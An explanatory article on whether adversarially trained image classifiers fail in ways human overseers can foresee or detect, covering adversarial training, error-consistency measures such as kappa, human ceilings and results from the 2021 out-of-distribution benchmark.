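# Do robustly trained models fail in ways human overseers can anticipate?

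## What would it mean to anticipate a model's failures?

Robustness training methods make a machine-learning model more likely to keep its answer when something disturbs the input, such as noise over a photograph, an unfamiliar drawing style, or a change that an attacker has worked out in advance. Researchers developed these methods mainly for security and reliability, but some also hoped that the trained models would rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and so go wrong where people do. That would matter to an overseer, a person who checks a model's outputs or decides which of them need checking, because most people have a fair idea of where other people slip up. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can give people and models the same pictures and compare the answers one by one.

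### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label. A photograph at a common research size has 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 150,528 numbers in total. The classifier uses layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights to compute a probability for every label on a fixed list. The list for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 labels, including over a hundred kinds of dog. People do not sort the world that finely, so in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) mapped the 1,000 labels onto 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and airplane, and had people choose from the same 16.

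Training sets the weights. A program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is large when the classifier gave the correct label a low probability. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

A classifier trained this way can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on pictures that look identical to them, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network had classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. Changes too faint to notice made the network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called such altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise was far less effective than these changes. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly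 readable still left about half the answers correct, while much fainter adversarial changes left none.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a weighted sum is enough to explain why tiny input changes can make a network fail. Suppose a unit in the network adds up *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε*mn*. With 150,000 inputs, shifts too small to see add up to a large change. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so noise does much less damage.

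### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues already did so in 2014, cutting one network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method took its standard form three years later, when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single objective:

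$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *L* the loss. The inner part of the formula finds the change δ to the picture, no bigger than a limit ε, that causes the largest loss. 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over pictures drawn from the data. The outer part finds the weights that minimize this average. Ordinary training has the same form with δ fixed at zero.

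Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the limit. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the loss, and moves the value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value that is past the limit to the limit. After a few steps, the network trains on the altered picture with its original, correct label, as it would on an ordinary example. This changes the network's weights, so the next round needs new attacks.

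The approximation could have been a weak point, since a model trained against a poor attack may resist only that attack. Networks trained against an attack that took a single large step, for example, had no resistance to PGD. To check whether PGD was missing inputs with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same picture. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that attacks of this type can't find much worse inputs.

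The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, which is the way the size of a change is measured. Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so that one step is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 4/255 therefore lets every value move by up to four steps at the same time. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change, so the more values move, the less each can move. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and each photograph has 3,072 values. For one of these photographs, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows one value to move by half its full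 range, or all of them to move by a little over two steps.

Adversarially trained models, here called robust models, still make many mistakes. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest direct attack at ε = 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 scored 93.6% on ordinary pictures and 75.28% under a tougher set of attacks at the same ε, so it still misclassified about one ordinary picture in sixteen and a quarter of attacked ones. On ImageNet, the average robust model classified only 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. Compared with standard models of the same or similar design, robust models were on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, depending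 on the test. An overseer who switches to a robust model will therefore usually see more errors on ordinary pictures, which makes it more important what those errors are like.

### Other kinds of robustness training

Adversarial training is the best-known method, but there are others. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, for instance flipped, cropped, partly blanked out or blended with one another. Training on pictures with added random noise helps mostly against fine-grained disturbances. Restyling replaces a picture's surface texture. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, trained a network on a restyled version of ImageNet, and it shifted from recognising objects by texture to recognising them by shape. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*,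 combined restyling with computer-generated pictures and reached 93.54% accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

Another approach is to train on very large and varied collections of images. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, is far more robust to unfamiliar images than earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to which pictures were in the training set, rather than to their number or the captions. However, such collections make robustness harder to test. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that blur and digital corruption are common on the web, so many older tests of unfamiliar images no longer contain anything unfamiliar to models trained on these collections.

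### Human-like, foreseeable and detectable errors

"Failing in ways people can anticipate" conflates three properties of an error. An error is human-like if people also tend to get that case wrong. It is foreseeable if a person can predict it before seeing the model's output. It is detectable if a person who sees the output recognises that it is wrong.

An invented example shows how much these differ. A model sorts 1,000 photographs from a nature reserve's cameras by animal, labelling those without an animal "empty". A warden oversees the model. It gets 940 right, and its 60 mistakes fall into four groups.

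| Photographs | Model's label | Mistakes | Human-like? | Foreseeable? | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various animals, with a date stamp in the corner | heron | 24 | no | yes, once the warden knows the rule | yes |
| Hares at dusk | rabbit | 20 | yes | yes, as a group | no |
| Stones that look like toads | toad | 6 | yes | no | no |
| Clear daylight pictures with nothing in common | various, such as "owl" for a deer | 10 | no | no | yes |

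A model's error can be easy to foresee even if no person would make it. Suppose all the training pictures of herons came from one camera that printed the date, and the model now calls a badger a heron when the photograph has a date stamp. Once the warden learns about the camera, such errors are very easy to foresee, and the warden can set aside every stamped photograph before running the model.

The hares are the opposite case. Anyone who has watched hares and rabbits in poor light would expect the model to confuse them, even without knowing anything about how it works. But looking at the photographs doesn't help much, because the warden also mistakes the hare for a rabbit and accepts the model's label. The warden knows which pile to distrust but not which pictures in it are wrong. That knowledge is still useful if there is another way to check, such as a thermal camera or a specialist.

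A warden who mistakes a stone for a toad lacks even that, having no reason to expect a mistake. The ten scattered errors are each obvious at a glance, but someone would have to look through a thousand photographs to find them.

Foresight without detection also occurs in experiments. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had people do sorting tasks with advice from a simulated AI, and warned some of them about the kinds of case where the advice was usually wrong. In one task, participants had to pick out fake hotel reviews. The AI was right on only 20% to 40% of very short reviews and of reviews full of exclamation marks. The warning did not improve participants' performance on those reviews, probably because they could not tell fake reviews from real ones themselves and so did not know when to overrule the advice. In another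 task, participants had to tell apart two species of woodpecker. They could do this unaided, did worse when shown the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when they were also warned. So people can miss errors they are able to detect if they don't expect them. The groups were small, with about 25 people per condition, but the two tasks suggest that foresight and detection are separate. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a method for identifying potential harms before an AI product is built, likewise scores how often users expect errors separately from how easily they notice them.

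Whether people can foresee a model's errors may have little to do with whether those errors are human-like. Cabrera and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that people worked best with systems whose errors consistently followed a simple rule. The date stamp example fits that description better than the hare example does.

### The hope and the worry

The argument for expecting human-like errors from robust models goes back to *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial training makes a model insensitive to a chosen set of changes to its input. If people are insensitive to those changes too, the training should push the model towards the features that people use. Engstrom and colleagues called this a "human prior". To support it, they altered one photograph until the network's internal representation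 of it matched that of a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary network, but came to resemble the second when they used a robust one. Images with similar representations in the robust network therefore also looked similar to people.

This is evidence about features. The hope also requires that models using similar features to people make similar mistakes, which may not follow. Tiny changes to colour values are a small part of what people ignore. People also recognise a chair when it is upside down or in fog, and the training objective does not require this. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the training constrains a model's answers only close to natural images, and gives no direct guidance on where one category should end and another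 begin further out. Whether similar features lead to similar mistakes therefore has to be tested. Geirhos and colleagues, who quoted the "human prior" argument as a hope, tested it by comparing five robust models with people picture by picture. They used error consistency, which measures how far two classifiers are right and wrong on the same pictures beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

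Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why overseers should care whether they can anticipate a model's failures. Human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and increase with tiredness, so people can guess when to expect them. Societies have built checks around these patterns. For example, hospital staff count surgical instruments and casinos rotate their dealers. The same checks would work on AI systems that made human-like mistakes, but stranger errors would require new ones. Schneier and Sanders write about language models, but their reasoning applies to other models too.

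Their examples also suggest why this is difficult. Counting instruments works because the count does not depend on the surgeon's memory, which may have failed. A warden who looks at a dusk photograph is not an independent check in this way, because he repeats the judgement that the model got wrong. The worry is that the model and its overseer will get the same cases wrong. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people and an AI of similar accuracy made largely the same types of mistakes, which limited how much learning the AI's confidence could improve people's decisions.

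The hope is mostly about foreseeing errors and the worry is mostly about detecting them, so both can be right about the same model. Suppose robustness training replaced the reserve model's 34 strange mistakes (the date stamps and the scattered ones) with 34 more of the hare kind. Accuracy would stay at 94%. The warden could now foresee 54 of the mistakes instead of 44, but the number that would go undetected even if someone looked at every photograph would rise from 26 to all 60.

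## How is agreement between human and model errors measured?

Accuracy measures how many cases a classifier gets right, but doesn't show which ones it gets wrong. Two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 pictures right may miss the same ten pictures or two completely different sets of ten. In 1964, the psychologist David Green argued in work on hearing that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus. He also argued that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models once the models had improved.

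Error consistency, written κ (kappa), summarizes a picture-by-picture comparison in one number. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted it from Jacob Cohen's 1960 statistic for measuring agreement between two raters, and applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong.

### Calculating error consistency

Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 pictures. The person gets 75 right and the model gets 60 right, as follows.

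| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

For this purpose they agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. That happens on 50 + 15 = 65 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.65. Much of this would occur even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. By chance alone, both would be right on 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 of the pictures, and both wrong on 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.55. For any two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

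$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here κ = (0.65 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.22. A κ of 1 means the person and the model are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts, and a negative κ means they agree less often than that. Of the 40 pictures the model gets wrong, the person also gets 15 wrong, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

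The correction for chance matters most when both classifiers are accurate, because without it any two accurate classifiers would look similar. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) points out that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of pictures.

Athreya and Malladi also rewrite the formula in a way that makes its meaning clearer. Let *m* be 1 for a picture that the model gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong, and let *p* be the share of people who get that picture right. Then

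$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The covariance is positive when the model tends to succeed on the pictures that more people get right, so κ measures whether the pictures that are hard for people are also hard for the model. The example has only one person, and the covariance is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, which again gives κ = 0.22.

A human and a model can get the same images wrong for several reasons. For example, a photograph taken in near darkness is hard for any classifier. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore treat consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two classifiers using the same strategy. An overseer may care less about the reason, since a picture that both the human and the model get wrong is a problem either way.

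### How accuracy limits κ

Although κ corrects for accuracy, its possible range still depends on accuracy. In the example, the person is right on 15 more pictures than the model, so they must disagree on at least 15. Observed agreement therefore can't exceed 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| = 0.85, which caps κ at (0.85 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.67. κ reaches this maximum when the model gets wrong every picture that the person gets wrong. The lowest possible observed agreement is |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1| = 0.35, which gives a κ of −0.44.

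The cap falls as the two accuracies move apart. If the model got all 100 pictures right, observed agreement would be 0.75, because the two would agree only on the 75 pictures the person got right. Expected agreement would also be 0.75, so κ would be 0 no matter which pictures the person got wrong. If both were perfect, there would be no errors to compare, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

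This makes κ hard to interpret for very accurate models. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest κ that any model could reach on a widely used set of human answers to distorted pictures. The maximum was 0.674, for a model with 67% accuracy, and it fell towards 0 as accuracy approached 100%. A low κ can therefore mean that a model fails in strange ways, or only that it rarely fails at all. Only the first would worry an overseer, so κ needs to be read alongside the accuracy of both the model and the people.

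### The 2020 experiment

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested sixteen standard image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, against human answers from the earlier experiments on texture and shape. Ten people had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 everyday categories. There were three kinds of altered picture:

- 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another
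- 160 line drawings, made by running an edge detector over photographs
- 160 silhouettes, filled in with black

The researchers also used ordinary photographs, with two observers, as a baseline.

On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a common image classifier. CORnet-S has feedback connections modelled on the brain, and its makers had presented it as the best available model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Its κ with people was 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so they made much the same errors despite their different designs, and those errors bore little relation to human ones.

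Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. They may well be right, but the limits on κ weaken part of their evidence. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that many such comparisons pair people with models of very different accuracy, which lowers the highest κ they can reach, whichever pictures each gets wrong. The last column below applies the cap formula to the 2020 experiment's accuracies for the average person and ResNet-50, counting a cue-conflict answer as correct if it matches the shape.

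| Pictures | Average person | ResNet-50 | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | about 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | about 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | about 0.55 |

On cue-conflict pictures, ResNet-50's κ with people would have been far below the human figure of 0.331 even if people had also got right every picture it got right. Its κ of 0.068 was more than half of the maximum possible. On line drawings, κ was almost guaranteed to be close to zero. Silhouettes are a fairer test, and on them κ with people rose as the networks became more accurate on ImageNet.

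None of this makes the networks more human-like. A classifier that misses 86% of line drawings, most of which people recognise at a glance, fails in a way that people do not. That difference is already visible in its accuracy, and κ adds very little.

### Copying and confidence intervals

Klein and colleagues made κ easier to interpret by separating the effect of accuracy from the overlap in errors. They imagine a second classifier that, on each picture, copies the first one's result with some probability and otherwise answers independently. Copying is only a way to describe the overlap, since the model never sees the person's answers. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, κ equals the copying probability, so a κ of 0.3 means the results match as if one had copied the other on 30% of pictures and answered independently on the rest.

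When the accuracies differ, κ is the copying probability multiplied by a mismatch factor:

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \cdot \frac{1 - \big[p_1^2 + (1-p_1)^2\big]}{1 - \big[p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\big]}$$

Here *p*₁ is the accuracy of the classifier being copied. In the worked example, if the model copies the person, the factor is 0.375 / 0.45 = 0.83 and the copying probability is 0.22 / 0.83, or about 27%. If the person copies the model, the probability is about 21%, so anyone using this description has to say which one copies the other.

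The factor is always 1 if the classifier being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time when comparing several models of different accuracy with the same people. Then a model does not score lower just for being more accurate.

They also addressed the more basic problem that most earlier studies reported κ without any margin of error. They estimate one by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws pictures from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It recalculates κ on the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

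These intervals are wide. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials, roughly as large as the difference between human-human and human-model consistency that researchers were trying to measure. For the 100 pictures in the worked example, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval from about 0.03 to 0.41. With 1,000 pictures and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.16 to 0.28. Small samples also tend to underestimate κ when accuracy is very high or very low, because in some of the redrawn sets one classifier gets everything right or everything wrong.

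Klein and colleagues recalculated the results for 52 models on a 2021 benchmark of 17 sets of altered pictures. The main finding held: people were still more consistent with one another than any model was with them. The ranking of models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been the second most consistent with people.

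To find out whether robustness training makes errors more human-like, researchers have to compare a robust model with an ordinary one, but these experiments are worst at measuring differences between models.

For future experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. The 75% target is a compromise with their advice about 50%, because people lose motivation when a task is too hard. The cue-conflict test of 2020 had enough trials and suitable human accuracy, but the models were far too inaccurate. The line drawings and silhouettes had only 160 trials each.

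### When both give the same wrong answer

κ records that a person and a model were both wrong on a picture, but not whether they gave the same wrong answer. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, illustrate the gap with two systems of almost equal accuracy, one of which labels bears as cats while the other labels them as books. If both fail on the same bears, κ treats them as identical. Most people would find the first system's mistakes easier to understand.

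Xu and colleagues proposed a second measure, misclassification agreement, which uses only the pictures that both classifiers get wrong. The simplest version is the share of those pictures to which both give the same wrong label. The full version corrects for chance as κ does, because two classifiers that both overuse the label "cat" will sometimes agree on a wrong label by accident.

In the worked example, the person and the model were both wrong on 15 pictures. Suppose they gave the same wrong label on 9 of them, a raw agreement rate of 60%. Across all 15, the person said "cat" six times, "dog" six times and "bear" three times, while the model said "cat" nine times and "dog" and "bear" three times each. Chance agreement is then (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36, and the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.38.

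The nine matching errors, such as the hares that the warden also took for rabbits, are probably the more dangerous ones for an overseer. On the other six pictures, the person is also wrong but has a different answer in mind from the model's, and the disagreement may prompt a second look. κ gives all fifteen pictures the same weight. A newer similarity measure for language models also depends on which answers the two systems gave.

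The two measures can give different results for the same pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied both to 31 models and 14 types of distortion, after grouping the distorted pictures by how much they lowered human accuracy. On very low-contrast pictures, people agreed strongly about which ones they could recognise, but hardly at all on the wrong labels they gave to the rest. Presumably people guess when a picture is too faint to make out. With some mild distortions, people differed more over which pictures they got wrong, but when two people failed on the same picture, they often gave the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues suggest that these distortions create misleading cues that lead different observers to the same mistake.

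Misclassification agreement counts only the pictures that both classifiers got wrong, so it may rest on a handful of them when the classifiers are accurate. In the example, only 15 of the 100 pictures counted.

### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so researchers compare a κ of, say, 0.3 between a model and people with the agreement between people on the same pictures, which they call the human ceiling. Wolff and colleagues give an average κ of 0.43 between people on the 17 sets of pictures in the 2021 benchmark.

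Agreement varies widely between pairs of people. Athreya and Malladi used 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 experiment and found a mean κ of 0.489, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs. Some people's errors are much more typical than others', so a model's errors may resemble one overseer's quite closely and another's hardly at all.

The ceiling of 0.43 is not a mathematical maximum, because a model could agree with the average person more than people agree with one another. Each person makes some errors that others don't, through lapses of attention or slips of the hand, and these lower the agreement between any two people. A model that failed only on the pictures that most people miss would not make these individual errors. This is why the maximum that Wolff and colleagues calculated, 0.674, can be so far above the ceiling.

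Some recent models have reached the human ceiling on at least one test. Of the 45 models that Athreya and Malladi tested on the silhouettes, 34 were more accurate than people. Thirty of those 34 fell short of the human ceiling, with a median of 78% of it. The other four, all commercial models, had a κ between 0.54 and 0.59, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Athreya and Malladi interpret this as parity with people, because the most typical of the ten observers scored 0.616 against the other nine, and 80 pictures are too few to separate such figures. The result is still a change from 2020, when the average network recognised only about half of these silhouettes. By contrast, Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that none of their models came close to the human ceiling, though they tested older models and mostly other kinds of distortion.

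How long people look at a picture also affects the ceiling. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about 960 pictures under two conditions. In the first, the picture appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question followed. In the second, people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Accuracy rose from 66.9% in the first condition to 81.0% in the second, and the κ between one participant and the majority of the others rose from 0.37 to 0.63. Thirteen of 20 models were more accurate than people in the first condition, but only six were more accurate than people in the second.

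Most of the evidence on image classifiers comes from experiments in which people saw each picture only briefly. In the 2021 benchmark, they saw it for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that cut short further processing. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to a version of CLIP, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining. The blur that worked best removed roughly the fine detail that human vision loses in a 200-millisecond view. Part of the gap between people and models may therefore exist because the models received more detail.

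An overseer can usually look at a picture for longer than a glimpse, and may make different errors as a result. Wolff and colleagues expect that, with more time, people would make so few mistakes on the benchmark pictures that most would be random slips, making κ hard to measure. Kang and colleagues found that agreement rose with viewing time, but their questions were hard enough that people still got about a fifth wrong. So a κ measured on glimpses is a reasonable guide to which pictures are hard to take in quickly, but a weaker guide to what a careful overseer would miss.

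### Error consistency and foresight

κ measures how human-like a model's errors are, not how foreseeable. In the nature reserve example, the warden could foresee 44 of the model's 60 mistakes on 1,000 photographs: the date stamps and the hares. Suppose the warden, working alone, would get only the 20 hares and the 6 toad-like stones wrong. The κ between the warden and the model is then 0.59.

Suppose the model's ten scattered mistakes became ten more date-stamp mistakes. The warden could foresee 54 errors instead of 44, but κ would stay at 0.59 because the warden would still get all of those photographs right. If instead all 34 of the model's strange mistakes became hare mistakes, the warden could again foresee 54 errors, but κ would rise to its maximum of 1.

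To measure foresight, researchers have to ask people to predict a model's errors before showing them its answers. The participants in the experiments described here only classified pictures or answered questions about them.

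## Does adversarial training make errors more like human errors?

Adversarial training probably makes an image classifier's errors slightly more human-like. The gain is small compared with the remaining gap between the classifier's errors and people's, and the training also creates new errors on pictures that people find easy. Most of the evidence comes from the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues.

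### The 2021 benchmark

The benchmark has 17 sets of out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the photographs the models trained on. Five sets use other kinds of picture: sketches, photographs restyled as paintings, and the line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures from the 2020 experiment. The other twelve degrade ordinary photographs, mostly at several strengths. Some remove or swap colours, lower the contrast, add noise or rotate the picture. Others filter out fine or coarse detail, or scramble the picture's structure. Three use "eidolon" distortions, which shift small parts of the image so that it looks smeared.

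In a darkened laboratory, ninety people classified pictures shown for 200 milliseconds each, giving 85,120 answers in total. Only four to ten people saw each set, but they all classified the same 160 to 1,280 pictures. An earlier experiment with the same twelve kinds of degradation had shown different pictures to different people, so it could not be used to compare errors picture by picture. The scores leave out undistorted versions of the degraded photographs. They also leave out distortions so strong that people averaged below 20% correct, because people who are guessing have no pattern of errors for a model to match.

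Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on these pictures. Five were ResNet-50 models trained with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. A budget of 0 means ordinary training, so that model is the control for the four robust ones. At this picture size, a budget of 3 is enough to change every colour value by about two steps out of 255.

### More shape bias, but more fragility

Shape bias is the tendency to classify by outline when outline and texture conflict. Researchers measure it on cue-conflict pictures as the percentage of shape choices among all shape or texture choices. People score about 96%. Among the five ResNet-50 copies, shape bias rose with every increase in the budget, and the most robust copies scored higher than nearly all the other models.

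*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) found the same shift in other networks and under the ℓ∞ norm. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave the shape answer on 17.4% of all cue-conflict pictures, and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 gave it on 44.0%. People gave it on 77.6%.

This is a real change in what the network responds to, but shape bias is a loose measure of human-likeness. It ignores every picture on which the model chose neither category, so, as Wolff and colleagues point out, a model could score highly by getting a few shapes right and giving nonsense answers for the rest. A high score also doesn't show that a model uses an object's overall form. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on simple shapes hidden in natural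 scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs, one of the most shape-biased networks by the usual measure, still grouped these pictures mainly by scene.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that stronger adversarial training made models more vulnerable to ordinary image degradation, although they had hoped robust models would cope better with unfamiliar pictures in general. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, the robust ResNet-50 was 32.1% accurate on low-contrast pictures, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary one.

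Many of these new errors are not human-like. People averaged 66.1% on the low-contrast pictures and 84.5% on the rotated ones. But an overseer could learn that a robust model does badly on such pictures, and then set them aside or turn the rotated ones upright before the model sees them.

### How much κ rose

Geirhos and colleagues' main conclusion about robust models was negative, but their appendix shows that chance-corrected agreement with people (κ) rose as the perturbation budget grew. The last column below gives the observed agreement before correcting for chance.

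| ℓ2 budget | κ with people | Accuracy on the benchmark | Observed agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0.178 | 54.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| 1 | 0.224 | 54.7% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 0.239 | 53.0% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 0.240 | 50.1% | 64.9% |

Most of the rise came by a budget of 1, and there was almost none between 3 and 5, although accuracy kept falling.

Gavrikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark on more networks. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50, and WideResNet-50-2 is a larger one. XCiT-S12 is a transformer, a design that lets every part of a picture influence every other part. The robust versions below were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 or an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

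| Network | κ, ordinary training | κ, ℓ2 training | κ, ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.186 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.239 | 0.247 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.240 |
| XCiT-S12 | 0.195 | not tested | 0.241 |

κ rose in all seven comparisons, by between 0.040 and 0.068. The choice of norm made little difference. Nor did size bring steady progress, since the largest robust transformer they tested had a κ of 0.227, lower than the two smaller ones. The two studies are less independent than they look, because both took their ResNets from the same public release. The ℓ2 result for ResNet-50 is therefore one finding reported twice, not a replication.

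For the networks in the table, adversarial training closed between a sixth and just over a quarter of the gap to the human ceiling of 0.43.

The gain looks even smaller when counted in pictures. Wolff and colleagues report that the average person's accuracy on the benchmark is 72%. We can combine this with the accuracies and observed agreement above to calculate how many errors a network and a person share. In 1,000 pictures spread evenly across the benchmark, the control network gets 455 wrong, and the average observer also gets about 195 of those wrong. With a budget of 3, the network gets 470 wrong and shares about 207 of those errors with the observer. With a budget of 5, the figures are 499 and about 214. The share of the network's errors that a person would also make is therefore 43% for the control, 44% with a budget of 3, and 43% with a budget of 5.

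κ can rise noticeably on such a small change because, at these accuracies, an increase of 0.06 takes only about 15 more shared errors per 1,000 pictures. For an overseer, the practical difference is slight. More than half of even the most robust network's errors fall on pictures that the average person recognised from a 200-millisecond glimpse. People reviewing the outputs could catch most of those errors, but they could not have foreseen them by asking which pictures people find hard.

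The robust models' errors also remained similar to those of other networks. Geirhos and colleagues show every pairwise comparison in the main text only for the sketches. On those images, most models, including the robust ones, made much the same errors as one another regardless of design or training. People's errors agreed closely with each other's but little with those of most models.

### Could changes in accuracy explain the gain?

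A difference in accuracy between a network and people limits how high κ can be. Adversarial training could therefore raise κ just by bringing the network's accuracy closer to people's, even if the pictures it gets wrong are no more like the ones people get wrong.

We can check this using the accuracies that Gavrikov and colleagues report. The table compares the ordinary ResNet-50 with the ℓ2 version on six of the 17 sets. The last two columns give the highest κ that each model could reach with a person of average accuracy.

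| Pictures | People | Ordinary | Robust | Highest κ, ordinary | Highest κ, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and greyscale | 88.7% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Eidolon I | 60.8% | 49.1% | 66.1% | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Cue conflict | 77.6% | 17.4% | 44.0% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Low contrast | 66.1% | 83.6% | 32.1% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Rotated | 84.5% | 73.9% | 63.8% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Noisy | 55.4% | 38.0% | 26.1% | 0.66 | 0.44 |

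On the first three sets, adversarial training brought the network's accuracy closer to people's, and κ could rise higher. On the colour and greyscale pictures, the network had been more accurate than people, so it got closer by becoming less accurate. On the last three sets, training moved the network's accuracy further from people's. On low-contrast pictures, it fell from well above human accuracy to far below it.

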